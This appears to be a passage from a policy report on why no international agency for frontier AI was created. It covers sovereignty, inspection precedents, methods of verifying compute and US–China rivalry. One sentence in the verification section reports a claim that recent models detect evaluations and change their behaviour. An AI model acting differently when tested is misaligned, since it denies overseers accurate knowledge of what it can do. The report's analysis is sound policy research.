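Restricting deployment and capping growth would have reduced states' sovereignty the most. If an inspector tests a model and reports a failure, the host government can still decide what to do, but an agency that can forbid the release takes that decision away.

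How much sovereignty states would have lost also depended on the agency's voting rule, which the post did not specify. If the agency had copied the IAEA and referred breaches to the UN Security Council, the United States and China could have vetoed any penalty against themselves. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia's vetoes protected Syria after inspectors found that it had used chemical weapons. An agency like the IAEA would therefore have taken much less sovereignty from the two main host states than the stronger body OpenAI's leaders described. It could have embarrassed them and learned some of their secrets, but it could not have forced them to comply.

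Most other governments would have given up very little sovereignty, and they might have gained a vote on what American and Chinese companies could release. Some countries, including Britain, fell in between. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the watchdog Sunak was proposing might have inspected it.

### How the host states answered

Joe Biden's administration did not back an agency in its statements at the UN, but it did not reject an IAEA for AI by name either. In its 2024 feedback to the Advisory Body, it called new mechanisms premature, which by implication included an agency, but sovereignty was not its main complaint. The administration was willing to accept an international obligation when it kept control of the enforcement. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which is legally binding but exempts national security,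 leaves governments to supervise their own companies and has no inspectors.

Under Donald Trump, the objection became explicit and much broader. The Security Council discussed AI at its 10,005th meeting, on 24 September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Axios (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the meeting that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* summarised the American position: the UN was the wrong venue, and countries should keep control of their own AI policies.

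The United States (2025) repeated the point on 27 October in a statement on military AI, calling efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive". At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said that governance had to serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local" (White House, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

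This argument relies on subsidiarity, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) defines as the principle that authority should rest at the lowest level where it can work effectively. It is a good argument for letting countries decide how their hospitals or schools use AI, but a weaker one when a model could harm people abroad, because supporters of an agency doubt that one government can manage such a model effectively.

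American officials also objected to sharing decisions with rivals. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) described a White House unwilling to let transnational organisations write standards that Russia and China could shape. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had criticised earlier international efforts for "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'". The plan also listed countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a policy action, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS notes that the administration chose to do this by reducing the role of such bodies rather than trying to lead them.

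Trump made the same case himself in his speech to the General Assembly, which Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts* dates to 22 September 2026. The Irish Times reported that he said Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. Vanguard's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) described this as a rejection of international supervision, and The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully* reported that he insisted the United States would not join global regulation of AI. That week Kratsios extended the objection to discussions that imposed no duties, telling the Security Council that dialogue "in this forum and in others, cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

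China was more supportive of the UN. At the same Council meeting its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged states to "form a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". The Irish Times concluded that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the UN, although China did not sign the Call for Control. But if "consensus-based" means that every state must agree, China could block any rule it disliked, and so could the United States. Fu spoke of coordinating development strategies, governance and technical standards, which would not require China to admit foreign officials to its data centres. CSIS thinks China favours UN-based governance partly to blunt American leadership and gain soft power. Supporting a framework it could veto would serve both aims and require China to give up little sovereignty.

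### India, the European Union and Singapore

At the Paris summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for collective global efforts to set governance and standards for AI, but India neither offered nor demanded inspection. His government's domestic guidelines of November 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

The European Union's members have already given an outside body several of the powers on OpenAI's list. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine companies that disobey. The 27 member states agreed to this inside a union with its own courts and a long record of common regulation, so the step was much smaller than it would be at the UN.

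Even in the European Union, states with AI developers to protect were more reluctant to regulate them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for the models underlying general-purpose AI and preferred codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany hoped to compete with the leading American companies. For global governance, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had called in September 2023 only for an expert panel on AI similar to the IPCC.

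Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the General Assembly in September 2026. He asked governments to explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards and said the world might need an institution to set common technical standards. Singapore would have had few frontier systems to open to inspectors, and it stood to gain much from having a say over the systems it imports.

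### Foreign inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence that sovereignty alone does not rule out an AI inspectorate. The treaty has been in force since April 1997 and has 193 members, including the United States and China. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which governments modelled on the IAEA. They visit private factories as well as military sites, because many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons.

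OPCW members declare plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities, and inspectors routinely check the declarations. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection". According to Wasil and colleagues, such an inspection can start at twelve hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse it. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so.

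On paper, this limits sovereignty in all three ways, but the negotiators reduced the exposure of secrets through a procedure called managed access. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to test samples only for the presence or absence of relevant chemicals, and let them choose rooms at random instead of seeing every room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons.

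American negotiators presented a draft in 1984 with very intrusive short-notice inspections. They later became more worried about their own secret military sites, and managed access helped make the treaty acceptable to them.

The US Senate consented to ratification on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but attached 28 conditions. One forbids sending samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory for analysis. Another requires a search warrant when the owner of a site does not consent to an inspection, and for a challenge inspection the warrant must rest on probable cause, the standard for criminal searches. In 1998 Congress also allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, a right the treaty does not give its members.

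The United States therefore accepted foreign inspectors but kept a legal way to stop them. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody tested the most intrusive power. Routine inspections took place at both American and foreign companies.

The bargain was easier for states to accept than an AI agency would have been. American law already required the destruction of most of the country's chemical weapons, so the treaty required other states to give up something the United States was giving up anyway. The American chemical industry supported ratification and had helped work out inspection procedures. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, so manufacturers would have lost export sales if their countries had stayed out. OpenAI's proposal had support from one leading developer, but it offered host states no comparable trade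 advantage and would have restricted a technology they wanted to keep developing.

Managed access also suits chemistry particularly well, because an inspector can confirm that a banned substance is absent without learning how the factory makes its legal products. A safety test of an AI model examines the valuable product itself, though a tester can query the model through an ordinary interface without receiving a copy of its weights. Britain's AI institute has tested American companies' models before release under voluntary agreements, so outside officials can do some of this work without taking control of a system. Those agreements did not require the companies or Washington to accept a foreign veto on release.

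The Biological Weapons Convention is a counterexample. In 2001, four years after the Senate's vote on chemical weapons, the United States rejected a protocol for checking compliance with it. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States was concerned about proprietary information and believed the inspections would not work. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said they would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". A government has little reason to accept inspections that it expects to reveal its own companies' secrets but miss other countries' weapons.

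### The states that nuclear inspectors need not visit

The IAEA is weaker evidence that powerful states will accept inspection, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament but does not require them to accept full safeguards. During the treaty negotiations, non-nuclear states such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would learn their industries' secrets while American competitors escaped scrutiny. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to put American nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, except those with direct significance for national security. The resulting agreement entered into force in 1980. It lets the IAEA choose sites from a list that the US government draws up and can remove sites from.

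India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely because it objected to a permanent division between states allowed to keep nuclear weapons and states forbidden to have them. It did join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which imposes the same ban on every state. India declared a chemical weapons stockpile in 1997 and later destroyed it under the supervision of foreign inspectors from the OPCW. However, chemical weapons also mattered less to India's security than nuclear weapons did.

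The same complaint about inequality has a longer history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one account she covers, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The plan would have given an international body control of raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, which is much more authority than the IAEA later received. Hatz also cites sovereignty concerns, growing Cold War tension and American domestic politics among the reasons the plan failed. The same account holds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb.

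An agency for frontier AI would have had to inspect the states with the most advanced systems, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the recognised nuclear powers from mandatory inspection. If the United States and China had received a similar exemption, the agency would have missed nearly all the models it was meant to check.

### Why sovereignty is only part of the explanation

The potential loss of sovereignty helps explain which powers were left out of the UN's plans. The power to restrict deployment, which would have taken the most sovereignty from host states, never reached a UN proposal. Verification would have taken less and stayed in the plans until the Advisory Body's final report. The states that resisted were also roughly those that would have lost sovereignty. The United States opposed new mechanisms, and China preferred consensus.

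The explanation works less well for the Trump administration's hostility to codes of conduct and open-ended dialogue, which take almost no authority from anyone. Officials may have feared that voluntary rules would later become binding, as Kratsios's warning about "drift" suggests. But they also objected to regulation itself and to Chinese influence, and CSIS reports that Kratsios called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". A government with those views would reject an agency even if membership did not reduce its sovereignty.

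The United States admitted Soviet inspectors to missile sites and OPCW inspectors to chemical plants, despite the intrusion on its sovereignty, because it wanted other countries to accept inspection too. Wasil and colleagues predict that states will likewise tolerate more intrusive checks on AI the more dangerous they believe it to be. States would also have to believe that the checks could catch a rival that cheated.

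## Whether an agency could have verified the use of compute

To catch a state that cheated, an AI inspectorate would have had to learn how many advanced chips exist, where they are, what their owners use them for, and what the resulting models can do. Each of these is harder to establish than the last, because there is less physical evidence and inspectors depend more on the owner's cooperation.

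Counting chips is the easiest part of verification, since manufacturers know how many they have made and sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

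A record of who bought a chip does not show which building it is in. Epoch AI has identified data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so an agency with legal powers and informants would presumably find more.

An inspector who found the chips could not tell by looking at them what they were being used for, because the same hardware can train a new model, run an existing one for customers or simulate the climate.

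Even an inspector who knew every calculation a company had run would have to test the finished model to learn what it can do. Jack Clark told the Security Council in 2023 that there were no standards for such tests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still considered the science of evaluating models to be at an early stage. Rost adds that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve the problem. Inspectors would also need to know what is running in a data centre to be sure that the model a company hands them is the one it uses.

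### What happens to a threshold when training gets cheaper

A treaty would need to define which training runs it covers. Suppose it covers any run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the figure in Biden's executive order. A single chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, roughly what NVIDIA's H100 manages in practice, would take almost 8,000 years to finish such a run. About 29,000 of these chips could finish it in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts.

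Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could get the same result two years later with a ninth of the compute, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW for 100 days. The training would fall far below the threshold, so the treaty would not cover the equally capable new model.

The data centre also becomes harder to see. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. The first site in the example is four times that size, and the second is less than half. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of a verification system to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

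Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. The table shows what the same run would require after two years at different rates, if it used the same chips and still lasted 100 days.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed (FLOP) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7,200 | 10 MW |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW |

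The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which continues the scientific assessment that Britain commissioned at Bletchley, cites a 2024 study that put the gain at two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the gain more directly, from models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The reductions ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten times a year, but the researchers had few examples and called the method "quite unreliable".

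A single annual rate may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. It finds that the ten-year gain for small models, trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, could be as little as 20-fold. At the scale of 2023's large models, 72 per cent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from one change, the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer design behind today's language models. If progress comes in jumps like this, a treaty that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year could be too strict for several years and then suddenly too lax.

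How much damage this does depends on what the threshold is for. An agency that had to monitor only the most advanced models could have kept the 10²⁶ threshold for years, because leading developers use better methods to build stronger models and not just cheaper ones. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, the largest training run two years later would need more than 700,000 of the example's chips and about 1,000 MW of power, which would be very hard to miss.

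An agency that had to supervise every model with a particular dangerous capability would have needed to keep lowering its compute threshold as that capability came to require less compute. Each reduction would have brought in more companies and eventually universities, including developers far behind the frontier. OpenAI's leaders, however, wanted an agency that left weaker models alone.

Regulators face pressure both to raise and to lower compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have "high impact capabilities". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that this figure is static while the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), co-written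 by a member of the campaign group PauseAI, calls for an expert panel to revise the threshold regularly, adjusting it whenever a new model matches the previous best on a broad set of tests while using less compute.

Their solution reintroduces capability testing, though they proposed a compute threshold partly to avoid relying on it. The solution also requires quick decisions. The European Commission can update its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, but members of a treaty might insist on approving each change. Russia's obstruction of the Wassenaar control lists shows how one member can delay such revisions.

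Compute thresholds on a model's main training run also fail to cover later improvements. After that run, developers can improve the model by training it further or by letting it compute for longer on each question.

### The proposed methods

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to check how states and companies use compute. Ansari groups them into twenty mechanisms and rates each on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has working systems or prototypes, and engineers could build a "near-term" one without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. The ratings are one author's judgement of published work, and classified projects may be further along.

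The table gives those ratings for the main methods. The last column is partly inference, since how much secrecy would be lost depends on the design.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips exist and who holds them | Near-term | Purchases and total capacity |
| Site inspection | Whether declared chips are where the owner says | Currently deployable | Equipment, layout and security arrangements |
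| Power monitoring | Whether a site is doing a lot of computing | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Scale and timing of activity |
| On-chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | Little beyond the location |
| On-chip metering | How much computation a chip has done | Requires R&D | Patterns of use |
| Checks on declared workloads | Whether chips did the work the owner reported | Requires R&D | Possibly code, data and model weights |

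**Chip registries** would give each advanced chip an identity and record its movements from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear accounts follow uranium. The main difficulty is keeping the record accurate after the first sale. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, already has this problem. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that BIS records show how many chips exporters have shipped over time, not how many are in a particular building now. Most buyers do not have to keep an inventory for BIS. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of checking export documents as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind complicated company structures.

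Site inspections need the least new technology. The owner of a data centre would submit a list of its chips and their serial numbers, and inspectors would check a random sample against the machines in the racks. Scher and Thiergart think that if governments allowed access, inspectors could immediately begin counting chips and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the IAEA's tamper-evident seals as a precedent for close checks on hardware.

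Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections highly for effectiveness but call them invasive, labour-intensive and expensive. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included a staged inspection. Inspectors who visit a declared site also learn nothing about undeclared ones, a weakness that allowed Iraq to hide its nuclear programme from the IAEA.

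**Power monitoring** relies on large training runs using a great deal of electricity for a long time. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. The 40 MW run in the example would use about 270 times as much. Utilities already measure consumption at this scale, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared site. But climate models and other scientific computing can produce similar demand, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead to false alarms.

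Adding other measurements helps. In one set of experiments that Ansari cites, software used data on power, network traffic and chip activity to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But the computing providers were cooperating, and nobody had systematically tested the software against an owner trying to disguise the training, the case that matters most for a treaty.

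**On-chip mechanisms** would make the hardware itself produce evidence. The version closest to deployment estimates a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS could introduce such checks in about a year and rate them as effective and not invasive, though the checks would reveal little while chips were being shipped or stored.

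Counting the computation is more difficult. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. More secure designs would add many small security circuits to the chip, or a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor it. Ansari reports that 10,000 of the small circuits would take up less than one per cent of an H100. Securing them against a government with its own laboratories would be harder than finding space for them. Ansari argues that the hardware only has to make tampering visible afterwards, as IAEA seals do.

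In one estimate that Ansari uses, chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Had the companies started in mid-2023, the chips would have become widespread between about the end of 2028 and the middle of 2031. The UN's Advisory Body had allowed only three years for setting up verification as a whole, so verification on that schedule could not have relied on new chips. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one design, which they think engineers could develop and test in under two years and then attach to existing chips.

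Some on-chip designs would also let an outside authority slow a chip down or switch it off. This is enforcement as well as verification, and a state that accepted it would give up much more than the secrecy of some business information.

**Checks on declared workloads** would test an owner's account of how its chips were used. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used. Inspectors would later repeat parts of the training and see whether the results matched. They would need a computing cluster that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

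Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe less direct alternatives. Devices between the chips could intercept the data passing among them and check it against the owner's declaration. Power sensors could check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done at the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to trust each chip. Inspectors would still need other methods to establish what the recording meant.

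Protecting secrets adds to the technical difficulty. The H100 has a "confidential computing" feature that can run code approved by both sides without revealing either side's private data. But according to the sources Ansari reviewed, it did not yet work for jobs spread across many chips, such as frontier training.

More efficient training also raises the standard these checks must meet. A data centre with 29,000 of the chips in the example provides about 69 million chip-hours in 100 days, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run would use nearly all of them. Inspectors could therefore rule out the run by confirming that the chips spent just a tenth of that time on other work. If training efficiency triples each year, the same model would need only about 7.7 million chip-hours two years later, and inspectors would have to account for almost nine-tenths of the data centre's activity to rule it out.

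### How much the technical gaps matter

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed. This is true of metering and proof of training, but Ansari also lists physical inspection as well suited to a treaty, and governments could have used that in 2023. Physical inspection alone would have allowed a basic inspectorate, but not one that could be confident about what every large data centre was doing.

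Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on technology on or around the chips, and three on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. They think the human methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Violators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. The methods Baker and colleagues describe also apply only to uses of thousands of chips over several months. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the run in the example would fall below that scale within two years.

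Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, yet they think many agreements could be verified even at short notice, because they believe access can often replace technology. Inspectors who can stay in a data centre permanently, examine its equipment and question its staff have less need for chips that report their own activity. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and treat cutting the power to monitored chips as a last resort when inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing.

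The difficulty of verification depends partly on how much sovereignty states will give up. A government that refuses to admit inspectors needs sophisticated remote monitoring to convince others that it is complying. When officials call AI impossible to verify, they may mean that they cannot verify it by methods their governments would accept.

### What inspectors can weigh

IAEA inspectors can weigh a container of uranium and send a sample to a laboratory. Testing the sample gives evidence of what the material is for, because most power reactors use uranium in which less than 5 per cent is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, whereas weapons typically use about 90 per cent. No AI agency could get similar evidence by examining a chip, because a chip used to train a dangerous model is physically identical to one used to forecast the weather.

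*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the central task of IAEA verification as detecting in good time whether a state has diverted "significant quantities" of nuclear material. For plutonium, the agency sets that quantity at 8 kilograms. This figure is based on the physics of a bomb, whereas the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability can fall ninefold in two years as training methods improve.

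Arms control has used other physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from a missile to tell one type from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trained experts can check such readings independently against objective standards, and that there is no equivalent way to detect potential harm from AI in advance. Researchers are trying to explain how models work by studying their internal computations, but the results are not yet conclusive enough for experts everywhere to accept.

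Chips are harder to verify than uranium but easier to verify than capability. Inspectors can count them, read their serial numbers and seal the rooms that hold them. But chips give off no radiation that a border detector could pick up, and their owners can use them for a permitted task one week and a forbidden one the next. The model they produce is a digital file, which someone can copy without leaving a gap in the inventory. The weights of the largest models run to terabytes, so a theft might be noticeable, but inspectors could not confirm by counting chips that no copy existed.

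The comparison with plutonium is less damaging to the case for an agency if the agency has a modest aim. IAEA inspectors track the material a country needs to build a bomb, not its skill at designing one, and an AI agency could have tracked compute for the same reason. Compute would have been a less stable guide to danger than plutonium, but an agency could still have used it to decide which developers to examine more closely.

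### The argument from a small number of suppliers

Supporters of compute governance reply that advanced AI depends on hardware that very few companies make. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging process that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory in those chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. An agency could have started with these companies and tracked each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

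American export controls rely on the same concentration, so governments know that it gives them leverage. Koopmanschap and Barten think a tracking system would be technically sufficient for new chips today, especially since governments could stop production as a last resort. But they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and an attempt to halt the world's supply of AI chips would face all of them.

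The reply is convincing on how many chips exist and fairly convincing on where they go. It is weaker on how owners use them, and it cannot establish what a model can do. It also applies mainly to future production. Inspectors would still have to find the chips already in circulation, including the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace to a company. Those would be enough for about 150 runs like the one in the example, if they performed as well as the chips in that run.

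Delay has made that task larger, because manufacturers have probably produced most of today's AI chips since 2023. A registry begun then would have had far fewer old chips to find. The suppliers' dominance may not last either. Ansari estimates it could weaken enough to undermine hardware controls by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones, as China builds up its own industry and developers learn to train models across many smaller sites. These dates are rough, but they leave little time for mechanisms that could take eight years to develop and spread.

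### Whether verification stopped the agency

Governments could have founded an AI agency in 2023 before verification methods were complete, as they did with the IAEA. The IAEA began work in 1957, four years before it had any safeguards document and decades before it had its current powers. An AI agency could likewise have started with a register of large data centres and a few voluntary inspections, and left the rest for later.

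States have even banned biological weapons without a formal verification process. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on consultation and voluntary exchanges of information. Without inspections, the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount. A government that remembered this would have had good reason to demand reliable checks before agreeing to limit its own AI development, but less reason to oppose an agency that began by counting chips and testing inspection methods.

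Governments gave verification little prominence in their public explanations. Sunak offered no technical reason when he gave up the idea of an IAEA equivalent in July 2023. Washington's 2024 complaint about disputed evidence comes close to the problem of measuring capability, but officials raised it as an objection to a scientific panel. Kratsios's later objection to global governance would apply even to an agency that could verify the use of compute perfectly. Officials may have raised verification in private or in less prominent statements, so this is evidence of how governments presented their case but does not prove their motives.

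Officials and analysts have raised the problem of verification. Guterres told the Security Council that AI tools could move around the world with little trace. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, said that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI was technically "practically impossible", according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the large number of users and the ease with which AI spreads into other systems. He was speaking as an analyst, three years after the first calls for an agency. A comprehensive ban would also be much harder to check than a rule for the largest training runs.

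Panda thinks the main obstacles to verifying nuclear agreements were political, though the available technology also set limits. Governments have sometimes worked together on technical doubts. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, before the two countries had ratified the limits they had signed on underground tests. Panda wants experts to begin similar preparations for AI now, even if an agreement seems unlikely.

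Researchers worked on AI verification between 2023 and 2025, many of them at think tanks and non-profits, and produced many designs but few working systems. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that the field still needed funding, pilot projects and attempts to break the proposed systems, and suggested that AI safety institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could pay. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues were still urging the United States, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, to speed up work on verification for agreements between parties that distrust each other. These appeals suggest that the field lacked money, but they do not show that governments spent nothing on it.

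Avellar and Grunewald, whose work is among the most practical, designed their methods to help the United States enforce its export controls, though they say the same tools could later support international agreements. The checks would help the United States trace chips sold abroad, but they would not let China or anyone else see what American companies do with the chips they keep at home.

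## US–China rivalry as an obstacle

Many people blame the lack of an agency on competition between the United States and China, which is also why the United States wants to trace the AI chips it sells abroad. An agency for frontier AI would need both countries' consent, and each may fear that limits would bind it more than its rival. A government that halts a training run loses something immediately but benefits only if the other government halts too, and it may not learn for months whether the other has done so.

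### The fear of stopping alone

Game theorists call this problem the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two countries have agreed to limit frontier AI, and each must decide whether to keep to the limit or race ahead in secret. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented.

| | China keeps the limit | China races |
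|---|---|---|
| United States keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China keeps the limit, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by keeping the limit and 1 by racing. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept the limit.

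Inspectors can change this. Let *p* be the chance that they catch a secret breach early enough for the other country to drop the limit too, and let *r* be each country's payoff from the open race that follows. A country that cheats an honest partner has an expected payoff of 5(1 − *p*) + *rp*. Keeping the limit gives it 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* is greater than 2/(5 − *r*). The next table gives the expected payoff from cheating for two values of *r*.

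| Chance of detection | If an open race is worth 1 | If an open race is worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 |
| 75% | 2 | −1 |

If both governments value an open race at 1, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching a cheat. If both think the race would be a disaster and value it at −3, a chance above one in four is enough. Weaker verification can therefore be enough when both governments fear the race.

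Even good inspectors don't guarantee an agreement. If a race is worth 1 to each country and inspectors have a 75 per cent chance of detecting cheating, a country that expects its rival to cheat gets 1 by racing from the start but an average of only 0.75 by keeping the limit. Two governments that distrust each other could therefore go on racing even though they could police a limit. If the race is worth −3 instead, keeping the limit is better even when the rival cheats. But when detection is unlikely, each country is still tempted to race in the hope that the other will give way.

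Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that winning the race is safe. If a country might lose control of what it builds, the payoff of 5 for racing alone is too high, and if it falls below the 3 from mutual limits, neither side gains by cheating, even without inspectors. The second is that the countries are equals. A country that expects to win an open race might value it at 4, more than it would get from mutual limits, and inspections would then give it no reason to accept limits.

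### From the chip controls to Geneva

The competition over compute was well under way when OpenAI's leaders published their proposal. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. On 7 October the administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), published by the Greek technology site InfoCom, dates the start of the tightening to 2019, when Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist.

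The controls gave the United States the option of slowing China down without slowing itself, which the payoff table leaves out. To appeal to Washington, an agency would have had to offer something better.

In October 2023 Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported discussions at the UN about an institution to govern AI. China also used the initiative to protest against US export controls, objecting to countries using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain.

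Two weeks later both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. Sunak had invited China, and a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended. But when governments agreed to check frontier models, they did so among allies. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of governments, including the United States, backed state testing of new models before release, without China. The network of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit also left China out.

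Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions and said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

The United States and China cooperated more at the UN General Assembly. China co-sponsored the American resolution of March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI. The United States then co-sponsored a Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. Neither resolution limited what either country could develop, so each could support the other's without giving up much.

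That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment addressed a specific danger, but it had no means of verification and did not affect the development of AI models.

### An American plan and a Chinese organisation

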